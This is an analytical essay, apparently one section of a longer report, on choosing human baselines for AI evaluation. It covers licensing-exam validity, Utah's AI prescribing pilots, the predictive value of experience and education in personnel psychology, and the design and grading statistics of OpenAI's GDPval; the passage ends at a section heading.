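Patients of physicians in the top quarter of exam scores had a 7-day death rate 8.0% lower, a readmission rate 9.3% lower and a 30-day death rate 3.5% lower than patients of physicians in the bottom quarter, according to fmread's summary of the study, *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*. Residency programmes had also rated the same physicians' competence at the end of their training, but ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) reports no link between those ratings and patients' outcomes, which suggests that observing people at work is not always better than testing them.

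A later study of more than 4,000 hospitalists who took ABIM's continuing knowledge assessment again found an 8% lower 7-day death rate among patients of the top quarter. Almanac, a publication on continuing medical education, puts the difference at 4.1 deaths per 1,000 hospitalisations. That adds up to many deaths across a country, but detecting a gap of that size directly between an AI system and physicians would require tens of thousands of patients on each side, which helps explain why people prefer exams.

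ABIM, which writes the exam and employs Gray, announced that "you can draw a straight line" from good scores to good outcomes. That claim is too strong for an observational study. Comparing score quartiles also leaves out the variation within each quartile. But the study supports using scores to rank physicians, which isn't possible from certification alone.

The evidence for lawyers is worse. *Putting the Bar to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues) compared results on Nevada's bar exam, which lawyers must normally pass to get a licence, with ratings of new lawyers by supervisors, peers and judges. Both the multiple-choice and essay scores had little relationship with the ratings.

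Part of this weakness is built into the comparison, because people who failed the exam don't become lawyers and nobody can rate their work. If $r$ is the validity coefficient among all candidates, the coefficient among those who pass is

$$r_{pass} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of exam scores among those who pass, divided by the standard deviation among all candidates. An exam that fails 40% of candidates has a $u$ of about 0.65, so a coefficient of 0.3 shrinks to 0.2. The correction can't rescue a relationship close to zero. It does mean that a weak correlation among practising lawyers is poor evidence that the people who failed would have done just as well.

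Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (2026) goes further than the Nevada result, telling lawyers that multiple studies found the exam doesn't predict who will be effective or ethical. The claim about ethics is doubtful, because a study of California lawyers in *Predictors of Bar Passage* found that those with lower scores were more likely to be disciplined or disbarred later. The scores had only modest predictive power, and the study did not conclude that low pass marks cause misconduct, but it projected that a lower pass mark would admit lawyers with a substantially higher chance of being disciplined. An exam can be somewhat useful for excluding people even if it is almost useless for ranking those who pass.

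Some states have started to assess prospective lawyers' work directly. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman point out in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* that a two-day written exam cannot test whether someone can counsel a client, investigate facts or negotiate. Oregon already has a small programme that some law graduates can take instead of the conventional exam, and Washington is introducing a portfolio-based route.

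### Why the inference fails for an AI system

Examiners don't test most of a lawyer's job. They assume that a person who answers the questions well can probably do the rest, and for people this is often a reasonable bet. A simple model shows how much depends on it. Let $x$ be a candidate's exam score in standard deviations above the average, $a$ the share of the job that the exam tests, and $\rho$ (rho) the correlation between tested and untested skills. The best prediction of performance over the whole job is

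$$\hat{P} = a\,x + (1-a)\,\rho\,x$$

If an exam tests a fifth of the job and the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, the prediction for a candidate at the 90th percentile ($x = 1.28$) is 0.77 standard deviations above average. Only 0.26 of that comes from skills the exam tested, and the other 0.51 is inferred from $\rho$.

In people, $\rho$ is positive because the same things produce both sets of skills. Mastering contract law usually takes years of study, and the patience and general ability it requires also help with a difficult client. A language model learns from text, which includes many exam questions and answers but few records of a lawyer noticing that a client has left something out. Its $\rho$ could be high or low, and a correlation measured in people can't be used to estimate it. If the system in the example had the same exam score but was 2 standard deviations below average on the untested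 work, its overall performance would be 1.34 below average.

Exam scores can still be useful for evaluating AI. Models that do well on one test often do well on others, so an evaluator could estimate $\rho$ by scoring many systems on both the exam and real legal work. But an evaluator who has already scored a system on real legal work has little need for its exam result.

The best-known attempt to describe an AI system by a licensing exam also had trouble with the reference population. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam. The score was 297, enough to pass everywhere that uses the Uniform Bar Exam, as Tech Brew (2024) noted. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, kept the score and changed the people:

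| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | About 90th | Not given |
| July test-takers | About 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th | 15th |

Many of the people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, so they tend to score lower. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as favouring a comparison with first-time test-takers, or with those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, and his figures depend on statistical assumptions about how each group scored. But the errors would have to be very large to put GPT-4 back at the 90th percentile of any group that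 resembles practising lawyers.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its percentile is only of historical interest. A perfect score by a current model would settle the argument about percentiles but would not reduce the uncertainty about $\rho$.

### Allowing AI systems to prescribe

Utah's regulators test AI systems on the licensed work itself instead of using exams. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can work with a licensing agency to relax a state rule for one company for a limited time. Its first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI system handles requests to renew existing prescriptions. The system is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a prescription for a controlled substance.

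The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, includes the company's evidence, a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of them, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. In at least 18% of cases, the system and the clinician disagreed about the most likely diagnosis but still had compatible plans, so agreement on treatment is evidently an easy test in urgent care. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study.

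Utah's pilots use agreement with licensed physicians as their main human standard. The requirements in the table come from the state's descriptions of each pilot, including the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported on the three newest pilots in October.

| Company | Work | Human standard | Status in late 2026 |
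|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewing nearly 200 common medicines | Agreement with reviewing physicians, after 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | Still in its first phase in August; first term ran to October, with any extension up to the office |
| Legion Health | Renewing some psychiatric medicines | Over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, then over 99% on the next 1,000 | Authorised for 12 months |
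| Nolla Health | Diagnosing milder acne and prescribing topical treatments | At least 95% agreement, and no missed rule for excluding a patient | Launched in September; runs to October 2027 |
| August AI | Renewing routine prescriptions | Benchmarks in its agreement, under physicians' review | Not begun by early October |
| Expect Fitness | Planning pelvic-floor therapy | At least 95% agreement, as for Nolla | Not begun by early October |

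Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during its first five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. A 91% agreement rate would fall well short of Legion's 98% requirement. However, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. If physicians agree with each other on only 91% of renewals, a 98% requirement holds the system to a higher standard of agreement than physicians themselves meet.

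The comparison would be more convincing if the reviewers had decided each case before seeing the system's answer, and if they didn't work for Doctronic. The state has started an independent review. Small samples can also miss rare errors. If a system made one dangerous error in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250. Measuring agreement also can't reveal a mistake that both the physician and the system make.

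In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had not heard about the agreement beforehand. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), pointing out that a physician still reviewed every renewal. That answers a concern about the first phase, but the pilot is meant to reach phases in which physicians check only a sample.

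The dispute is partly about which baseline to use. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the system should need access to a patient's existing medical records, and compares the information the system has with what clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription. Routine practice is a sensible standard for deciding whether patients would be worse off, but it may be a low one, since Doctronic's own proposal observes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The American College of Physicians (2026) instead wants AI systems held to "established standards of medical practice", which describe what physicians should do rather than what they typically do.

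A licence also gives the state someone to discipline. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability", and no agreement rate measures accountability. The office replies that its agreements do not license AI companies to practise medicine, that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription and that the usual licensing standards still apply to that physician. But the Doctronic agreement commits the state's licensing division not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, but Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company would be responsible in the way a doctor is.

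Federal law is unsettled too. Utah can waive only its own rules, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

A licence for AI systems is still only an idea. The State of Utah slides list it among several long-term options, modelled on a physician's career: training evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration, a "digital residency" monitored by the state, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. The slides set no performance level for any stage. The residency needs care because the end-of-residency ratings in Gray's study did not predict how patients fared. A digital residency would need to record what happened to the patients, and do so again whenever the company replaced the model.

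## How well experience, education and job titles predict performance

Most jobs don't require a licence, so an evaluator who wants to compare an AI system with expert marketers or bookkeepers has to choose the experts by years of experience, education or job title. For GDPval, OpenAI required at least four years' experience. Employers use the same criteria to choose among applicants, and personnel psychologists have studied for more than a century which of them predict good work.

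### Estimating a validity coefficient

Psychologists estimate a validity coefficient by correlating a predictor, such as a test score or years of experience, with a measure of performance, usually a supervisor's rating. In a predictive study, they record the predictor when people apply and collect the ratings months or years later. In a concurrent study, which is quicker and far more common, they test people who already have the job. A meta-analysis averages the coefficients from many studies, giving more weight to larger samples.

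The average is usually too low, partly because supervisors' ratings are unreliable. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and the correlation between their ratings is typically between 0.5 and 0.6. Nothing can predict the random part of a rating, so it pulls the coefficient towards zero. The standard correction is

$$r_1 = \frac{r_0}{\sqrt{r_{yy}}}$$

where $r_0$ is the observed coefficient and $r_{yy}$ is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same people. A reliability of 0.60 raises the coefficient by 29%, and a reliability of 0.52 raises it by 39%.

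The average is also too low because of range restriction, the same problem that weakens the link between bar exam scores and lawyers' performance. Scores vary less among the people hired than among everyone who applied, and psychologists undo the effect by running the earlier calculation for exams backwards:

$$r_2 = \frac{U\,r_1}{\sqrt{1 - r_1^2 + U^2 r_1^2}}$$

where $U$ is the standard deviation of the predictor among applicants, divided by its standard deviation among the people hired.

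Both corrections have had their most influential use in research on tests of cognitive ability, which measure general reasoning. In 1983 John Hunter analysed 515 studies of a test battery that the US Employment Service had given to workers in many occupations. In jobs of medium complexity the average observed coefficient was 0.28. Correcting for a reliability of 0.60 raised it to 0.36. Hunter estimated $U$ at 1.5, and putting that value into the formula gives about 0.50, close to the 0.51 he published. Almost half of the final figure comes from the corrections. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, made 0.51 the benchmark for 18 other ways of choosing staff.

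### The revised ranking

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-examined the meta-analyses behind that ranking, replaced several with newer ones and dropped the corrections they could not justify. Most of the coefficients fell. In the table, a structured interview is one in which interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers using a set guide, and a work sample is a test in which the candidate does part of the job.

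| Predictor | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Chance that the higher scorer is the better performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of education | 0.10 | Not revised | 53% |
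| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The last column converts the newest available coefficient into the odds for two people picked at random. If the predictor and performance follow a bivariate normal distribution (two bell curves with a straight-line relationship between them), then the difference between two people's scores has the same correlation with the difference in their performance. The chance that both differences point the same way is

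$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

with the arcsine in radians. A coefficient of 0 gives 50%, the odds of a coin toss, and a coefficient of 1 gives 100%. Years of experience don't really follow a bell curve, so the 52% is approximate, but no plausible adjustment would turn it into a useful guide to which of two people is better.

Even the best predictors in the table are only modestly accurate. An employer who always hires the candidate who scores higher in a structured interview will pick the worse performer in more than a third of random pairs. The coefficients also vary a lot around their averages from one setting to another. About 80% of them should lie between 0.18 and 0.66 for structured interviews, and between about −0.07 and 0.21 for experience.

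A predictor's value for setting a human baseline depends on how much selecting people by it improves the group's performance. With a coefficient of 0.07, the most experienced tenth of an occupation would perform on average at about the 55th percentile, with almost as much spread as the occupation as a whole. A group described as "highly experienced professionals" would therefore be only slightly better than average. Recruiting the top tenth on a work sample would put the group's average at about the 72nd percentile.

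### The dispute over the corrections

The fall in the figure for cognitive ability comes mainly from the treatment of range restriction. Meta-analysts can calculate $U$ only where they know how widely applicants' scores varied, which normally means predictive studies. They then applied it to every study, although about 80% were concurrent. Sackett and colleagues argue that this was a mistake, because the employers in concurrent studies had hired people by some other method. If an employer hires by interview and psychologists test the staff later, the spread of test scores shrinks only to

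$$u_x = \sqrt{1 - r_{zx}^2\,(1 - u_z^2)}$$

of its original size, where $r_{zx}$ is the correlation between interview and test scores, and $u_z$ is the remaining spread of interview scores. Hiring the top half of candidates by interview leaves $u_z$ at 0.60. With $r_{zx}$ at 0.5, about the highest value that the researchers found between different selection methods, $u_x$ is 0.92, so $U$ is only 1.09. If the employer had hired the top half on the test itself, $U$ would be 1.67.

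Hunter's $U$ of 1.5 would require a correlation of about 0.93 between the test and whatever the employers had used to hire the top half of their applicants. A correlation that high is hard to believe across hundreds of employers, most of which had their own ways of hiring.

Critics reply that range restriction has many causes, including promotions, dismissals and people drifting into jobs that suit them. They add that Hunter's data did show less variation in scores within each job than across all the jobs together. But people don't apply for every job in the economy, and the applicants for any one job are more alike than the workforce as a whole. Earlier work by Sackett found that the spread of scores was about 10% smaller among applicants than across the workforce. Reducing Hunter's $U$ by that much would still give a coefficient of about 0.46, so this correction alone doesn't settle the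 argument.

Better evidence comes from 264 later studies that used the same test battery and similar methods. In those studies, workers' scores varied 94% as much as applicants' scores. That implies a $U$ of 1.06, which would raise Hunter's 0.36 only to 0.38. The lower estimates are therefore more credible, though probably slightly too low because they include no correction for range restriction. When Sackett and colleagues assumed less reliable ratings and a generous amount of range restriction, their figure for cognitive ability rose from 0.31 to 0.36, still far below 0.51.

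In a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) accept that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies when the old and new selection methods are very similar, but they doubt that this is typical. They also report a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century in which cognitive ability had a correlation of only 0.23 with job performance, perhaps because fewer of the jobs were in manufacturing and more depended on teamwork. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomes the lower figures but considers any use of corrected coefficients for hiring "a dubious practice".

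The dispute over range restriction makes little difference to experience. Its coefficient is 0.06 before correction and 0.07 after, and the generous allowance for range restriction raises it only to 0.08. The dispute also doesn't explain why the figure for work samples fell from 0.54 to 0.33. The old figure came from a 1974 review, and the new one comes from a meta-analysis of 54 studies with 10,469 people. Schmidt himself adopted the new figure in an unpublished 2016 update.

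### Years of experience and practice at the task

The coefficient for experience fell because researchers began to measure a different kind of experience. The older figure of 0.18 came from comparing people who had spent different lengths of time in their current job. Employers choosing among applicants need to know whether experience gained elsewhere predicts performance in the new job. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) examined this and found a corrected coefficient of 0.06 across 44 samples and 11,785 people. Restricting the analysis to experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised the coefficient only to 0.07. The revised ranking uses that 0.07, so it does not independently confirm the meta-analysis.

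Experience before hiring was no better at predicting staff turnover, with a coefficient of 0.00. It predicted performance in training a little better, at 0.11. It also predicted job performance somewhat better when people had just started a new job, although few studies had looked at this. This last result matters for AI evaluations because a professional hired for a single task resembles a new recruit. Someone who has done similar work elsewhere may have an advantage on the first day that would disappear within a year.

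*The Relationship Between Work Experience and Job Performance* (Quinones, Ford and Teachout, 2001), an earlier meta-analysis, found a much higher average correlation, 0.27 after correction for unreliable ratings. It combined 44 correlations from 22 studies, with a total sample of 25,911, and is a version of work first published in 1995. Most of the studies measured time in a particular job, company or occupation, so their results included the effect of what people had learned from their current employer. The results would also reflect any tendency for weak workers to leave, which can make long service look more useful than it is.

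The coefficient depended heavily on what the researchers counted:

| Measure of experience | Coefficient | Chance that the more experienced person is the better performer |
|---|---|---|
| With a specific task | 0.41 | 63% |
| In a job | 0.27 | 59% |
| In an organisation | 0.16 | 55% |

Measuring experience by how many times someone had done a task gave a coefficient of 0.43, compared with 0.27 for measuring it by time. In one of the studies, army mechanics reported how many times they had repaired starters and generators, and the researchers compared those numbers with scores on a practical test. Counting repairs would work better than counting years of service because a mechanic can spend five years in a garage and hardly ever touch a generator.

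The result for specific tasks is less certain than its size suggests, because only about six of the 44 correlations measured experience at that level. The coefficient also varied with how researchers measured performance, from 0.39 for relatively objective measures, such as work samples and sales, to 0.24 for ratings. Studies like the one of mechanics measured experience by counting repairs and performance with a practical test, so counting tasks may look more useful partly because performance was measured better. Quinones and colleagues had too few studies to separate the two effects.

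They also suggest that ratings might hide the benefit of experience. Supervisors may judge people against what they expect from somebody with that much experience, and so give a struggling newcomer the same mark as an average veteran. If so, 0.06 underestimates the effect of experience on the work itself, because supervisors' ratings are the usual measure in this field. Even so, an evaluator recruiting tax accountants would learn more by asking how many returns of the relevant kind each had prepared than by asking when they qualified.

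### Years of education

The figure of 0.10 for education is old and hard to check. Schmidt and Hunter took it from a 1984 paper that reported little more than the average, and Sackett and colleagues left education out of their revised ranking because they had too little information to re-estimate it. The figure is also based on years of education, which count the same whether an accountant studied history or accounting, so it reveals very little about whether a relevant degree helps. It is weak evidence that "university-educated" describes a high standard of work, and even weaker evidence that specialised training is useless.

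### Job titles

Neither ranking has a coefficient for job titles. A single coefficient would be hard to interpret because a title is supposed to describe both a person's work and their seniority, and it can be wrong about either.

People with the same title often do different work. Quinones and colleagues cite research that measured how many tasks US Air Force recruits had performed, how often, and how difficult the tasks were. Recruits who had spent the same time in a job could differ drastically in the number and kinds of tasks they had done. *Putting Tasks to the Test* (Autor and Handel, 2013) used a representative survey of American workers and found that analytical, routine and manual tasks varied substantially within occupations as well as between them. These differences helped predict who earned more within the same occupation. Survey occupations are broader than most employers' titles,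 so there would be less variation among people with exactly the same title.

Such differences can change whether an AI system meets the threshold for automating a job. In the invented bookkeeping job, the AI matched the median bookkeeper at everything except settling disputes with suppliers. If disputes account for half of one bookkeeper's pay and a tenth of another's, the AI matches the median on tasks that account for 50% of the first bookkeeper's pay and 90% of the second's. With a threshold of 70%, it could automate the second job but not the first, even though both bookkeepers have the same title and may be equally good at every task.

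Employers also have reasons to make titles sound more senior. American federal law exempts many salaried managers from overtime pay if they earn more than a set amount. In *Too Many Managers* (2023), Cohen, Gurun and Ozel found that job advertisements for salaried positions with managerial titles became almost five times as common around that threshold. One advertised a front-desk assistant's job as "Director of First Impressions". They estimated that firms avoided about 13.5% in overtime costs for each such manager.

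That evidence concerns fairly low-paid jobs near a legal threshold, and it doesn't suggest that employers misuse specific titles such as "surgeon". But it is a reason to distrust general titles such as "manager" or "director" without a description of the work. If an AI system were compared with the median American who has "manager" in their title, the comparison group would include some people who manage nobody. The same problem arises when AI developers use job titles in their safety policies.

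### People who already have the job

All these coefficients come from samples of people who work in an occupation or have applied to join it, and these people are already alike in many ways. A predictor may distinguish them from the general public even if it barely distinguishes them from each other.

Suppose that training in accounting has a correlation of 0.7 with the quality of the tax returns people would prepare among all adults, but that training varies only a tenth as much among working accountants. If the same linear relationship holds in both groups, the correlation among accountants will be about 0.10, the same as the published figure for education. Accountants would still prepare far better tax returns than randomly chosen adults, and training would explain much of the difference. Corrections for range restriction don't remove this problem, because they estimate the correlation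 among applicants, and few people apply for accounting jobs without some training.

A low coefficient for experience is therefore a reason not to treat ten years' experience as proof of better work than five, but it does not justify recruiting the human baseline from the general public. Experience may help most at the beginning, as it may have for New York's uncertified mathematics teachers. Requiring a modest amount of experience would exclude complete beginners, and requiring more would probably improve the group much less.

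The coefficients also describe performance over months or years on the job, while people in an AI evaluation usually complete a short task. Psychologists distinguish typical performance, which depends partly on how hard people usually try, from maximum performance, which is what they can do when they try their hardest. In the 1980s, the US Army measured something close to maximum performance by having a trained observer watch soldiers do jobs such as repairing a radio and record each correct step on a checklist. Sackett and colleagues expect cognitive ability to predict maximum performance better than typical performance, since effort varies less when somebody is watching.

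A professional completing one paid task for an evaluator may work closer to their best than to their usual level, or may rush to earn the fee. We can't tell which from how the experts were chosen, and one task is a small sample of anyone's work. Even among supermarket cashiers, whose speed is easy to measure, the number of items processed per minute in one week correlated at only 0.80 with the number in another. Averaging four weeks raised the reliability to 0.95.

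## Experienced professionals as the baseline: GDPval

GDPval, a test OpenAI released in September 2025, uses experienced professionals as its baseline. OpenAI bases its claim that GPT-5.2 performs at a human expert level on this test. A grader from the relevant occupation compares a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one. The meaning of the scores depends on how OpenAI chose the professionals and how much of their work it collected.

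### The occupations and the tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. They chose the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each sector, except in retail, where they chose four, for a total of 44. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, so private detectives are listed under retail.

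To decide which occupations were digital, they used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates their frequency, importance and relevance. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled every task as digital or not. The digital share of an occupation is then

$$D = \frac{\sum_t s_t\, g_t}{\sum_t s_t}, \qquad s_t = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{f_t}{7} + \frac{m_t}{5} + \frac{r_t}{100}\right)$$

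where $g_t$ is 1 if task $t$ is digital and 0 if it isn't. The ratings for frequency, importance and relevance are $f_t$, $m_t$ and $r_t$, each divided by its maximum. An occupation qualified if $D$ was at least 0.6.

GDPval includes registered nurses, which suggests that its labelling of occupations as digital was generous. Its tasks cover only work that people can do on a computer, so a model that matches the nurses produces documents as well as they do, but hasn't been tested on caring for patients.

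GDPval's broad list of occupations suits a comparison with ordinary professional work, although *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET.

Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished piece of work. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to make an illustrated guide to handling reservations. The experts based the tasks on their own jobs. Half of the 1,320 tasks take a professional four hours or less, and the longest takes 605 hours.

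OpenAI's models screened each task for errors, and then people reviewed it in at least three stages. A generalist checked that it met the project's rules. A specialist judged whether it was typical of the occupation and whether a colleague could complete it from the information supplied. Another expert then worked with the task's writer until it was good enough. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the main results come from this "gold" subset.

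The tasks leave out work that involves talking to people, using private data or proprietary software, or drawing on much unwritten knowledge. The requests are also fairly complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Experts judged 89% of the full requests to be about as detailed as real ones, but a real employee can usually ask about missing details.

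### How OpenAI chose the experts

Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and a résumé that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI chose fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks, and its experts had 14 years' experience on average. Their former employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing and the US Department of Defense.

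This description is fuller than many benchmarks provide, and it covers most of the details about human participants that the STREAM standard calls for. But even all of those details might not show whether the experts were better than their colleagues.

This method lets an evaluator recruit people in 44 occupations without first designing a skill test for each one. Employers can also easily picture the people in the baseline, because they too hire on résumés and interviews.

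OpenAI's screening probably works better than counting years in the job, because it included an interview, but how much better depends on what OpenAI asked in it. The quiz came with the training for the project, so it may have tested knowledge of the instructions more than knowledge of accounting.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain the experts' standing is. If the screening correlates at $r$ with the quality of people's work, and performance follows a bell curve, the top tenth of applicants will average about $1.75r$ standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. If the screening worked as well as a structured interview ($r = 0.42$), their average would fall at the 77th percentile of applicants, compared with the 55th if they were chosen by years of experience.

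Those are percentiles among applicants, who may differ from the rest of their occupation. People with time to write tasks for an AI company could include both a retired law firm partner and a lawyer who can't find work. Promotions suggest that an employer thought well of someone, but a manager may not have built a spreadsheet herself for years. Matching GDPval's experts could therefore mean doing average work or distinctly good work, and their résumés aren't enough to tell which.

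### Grading and results

Graders see the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and they rank the deliverables. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. In the launch tests, each model attempted every gold task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

The grading was not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. A grader who recognised a model could have favoured it or marked it down.

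The best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. GPT-4o scored 12.5%. A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues reported roughly 74% wins or ties for the top model. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, which appears to be the latest win rate against humans from any laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gives scores from a different version of the test, GDPval-AA, and the results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* omit GDPval altogether.

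As with GPT-5.2, the score depends heavily on whether ties count. Epoch AI's GDPval page shows only wins by default, with an option to include ties.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares GDPval scores with how businesses use the company's models. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on relevant tasks tended to increase their use of the strongest models faster, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). The result is encouraging for GDPval, but with so few departments the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there might be no relationship.

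Part of the win rate reflects presentation, so a model can gain several points without improving the substance of its work. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its files carefully, mostly for layout problems, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, and the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The graders had reason to reward better formatting, since employers also care about how slides look.

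A model can also lose to a professional and still produce usable work. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. In about 29% of ratings, they judged it bad or catastrophic (catastrophic in about 3%), and in another 23% they judged it better than the human's.

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. If 29% of those losses were unfit for use, the unfit outputs made up at most about 18% of the total. GPT-5 might therefore have met a minimum standard of acceptable quality around 80% of the time, about twice its win rate. This estimate assumes that all its winning work was acceptable, which may be too generous, because unacceptable work can still beat a poor human deliverable.

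### How much the graders disagree

Patwardhan and colleagues score a judgement as 1 if the grader prefers the model, 0 if the grader prefers the human and 0.5 for a tie. If two graders give scores of $h_1$ and $h_2$ to the same work, their agreement is the average value of

$$1 - |h_1 - h_2|$$

The graders agreed with each other about 71% of the time. Two graders choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the actual agreement was less than halfway from chance to perfect.

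A simple model shows what this does to the scores. Suppose that one deliverable is always truly better and that each grader identifies it with probability $a$. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.71$$

which gives an $a$ of about 0.82. If the AI's work is truly better on a share $T$ of the tasks, its measured win rate will be

$$W = aT + (1-a)(1-T) \approx 0.176 + 0.648\,T$$

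On average, grader errors pull scores towards 50% without moving a model across that threshold. A true rate of 50% is still measured as 50%, but a true rate of 60% is measured as 56.5%, so two models that are 10 points apart appear only 6.5 points apart.

The formula overstates errors because some disagreement is a matter of taste. Two clients can want different things from the same report without either being mistaken. The formula also leaves out ties, which OpenAI's figure counts in GPT-5.5's favour. This is how GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% can exceed the formula's maximum of 82%.

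Small samples add further uncertainty. If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, the margin of error around 50% would be 2.2 points either way, and Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would fall just below that range. But the nine comparisons on each task share the same request and the same human deliverable. If all nine always came out the same way, there would be only 220 independent results, the margin would be 6.6 points, and 47.6% would be indistinguishable from 50%. The true margin is somewhere between the two. For a single occupation, with five gold tasks, it could exceed 40 points, so the gold subset contains far too little evidence to show that a model has overtaken lawyers but not accountants.

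### What a 50% win rate means

Each GDPval task includes one human deliverable, supplied by the expert who wrote the task, and graders compare the model's work with it. A 50% win rate, with ties counted as half, means graders prefer the model's deliverables as often as they prefer the experts'. It doesn't show that the model is as good as the median professional, because no other professional attempted the same task.

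Two hypothetical systems show why this matters. One, the steady system, outperforms exactly half of the professionals in the occupation on every task. The other, the uneven system, outperforms all of them on half of the tasks and does worse than all of them on the rest. In this example, the deliverables come from a random sample of those professionals.

| | Steady system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
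| Expected win rate in GDPval | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks passed if the standard is the 25th percentile | 100% | 50% |
| Tasks passed if the standard is the 75th percentile | 0% | 50% |

An employer would treat these systems very differently. It could hand half of the tasks to the uneven one immediately, while the steady one would do a mediocre job of everything. GDPval can't distinguish them because it has only one human deliverable per task, so each system wins about half the tasks and loses the others. More graders wouldn't help, since they would all be comparing against the same human work.

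The professionals who wrote the GDPval tasks may also have an advantage over their colleagues. They chose tasks they knew how to do, they had the original context, and they may have improved their deliverables in response to reviewers' comments. Another professional would start with only the request and the files, as the model does. If these other professionals won only 35% of comparisons with the task writers' work, a model that won 50% would be better than a typical colleague working from the same instructions.

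OpenAI could find out by asking a second professional to do each task. This would take about 1,500 hours, based on the average of 404 minutes per task that Patwardhan and colleagues report for the gold subset. Placing a model at a percentile among professionals would need many more people. Ten professionals per task would require about 13,300 extra hours, and the estimate for any one task would still have a standard error of about 16 percentage points near the median.

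### GDPval-AA and its missing human reference

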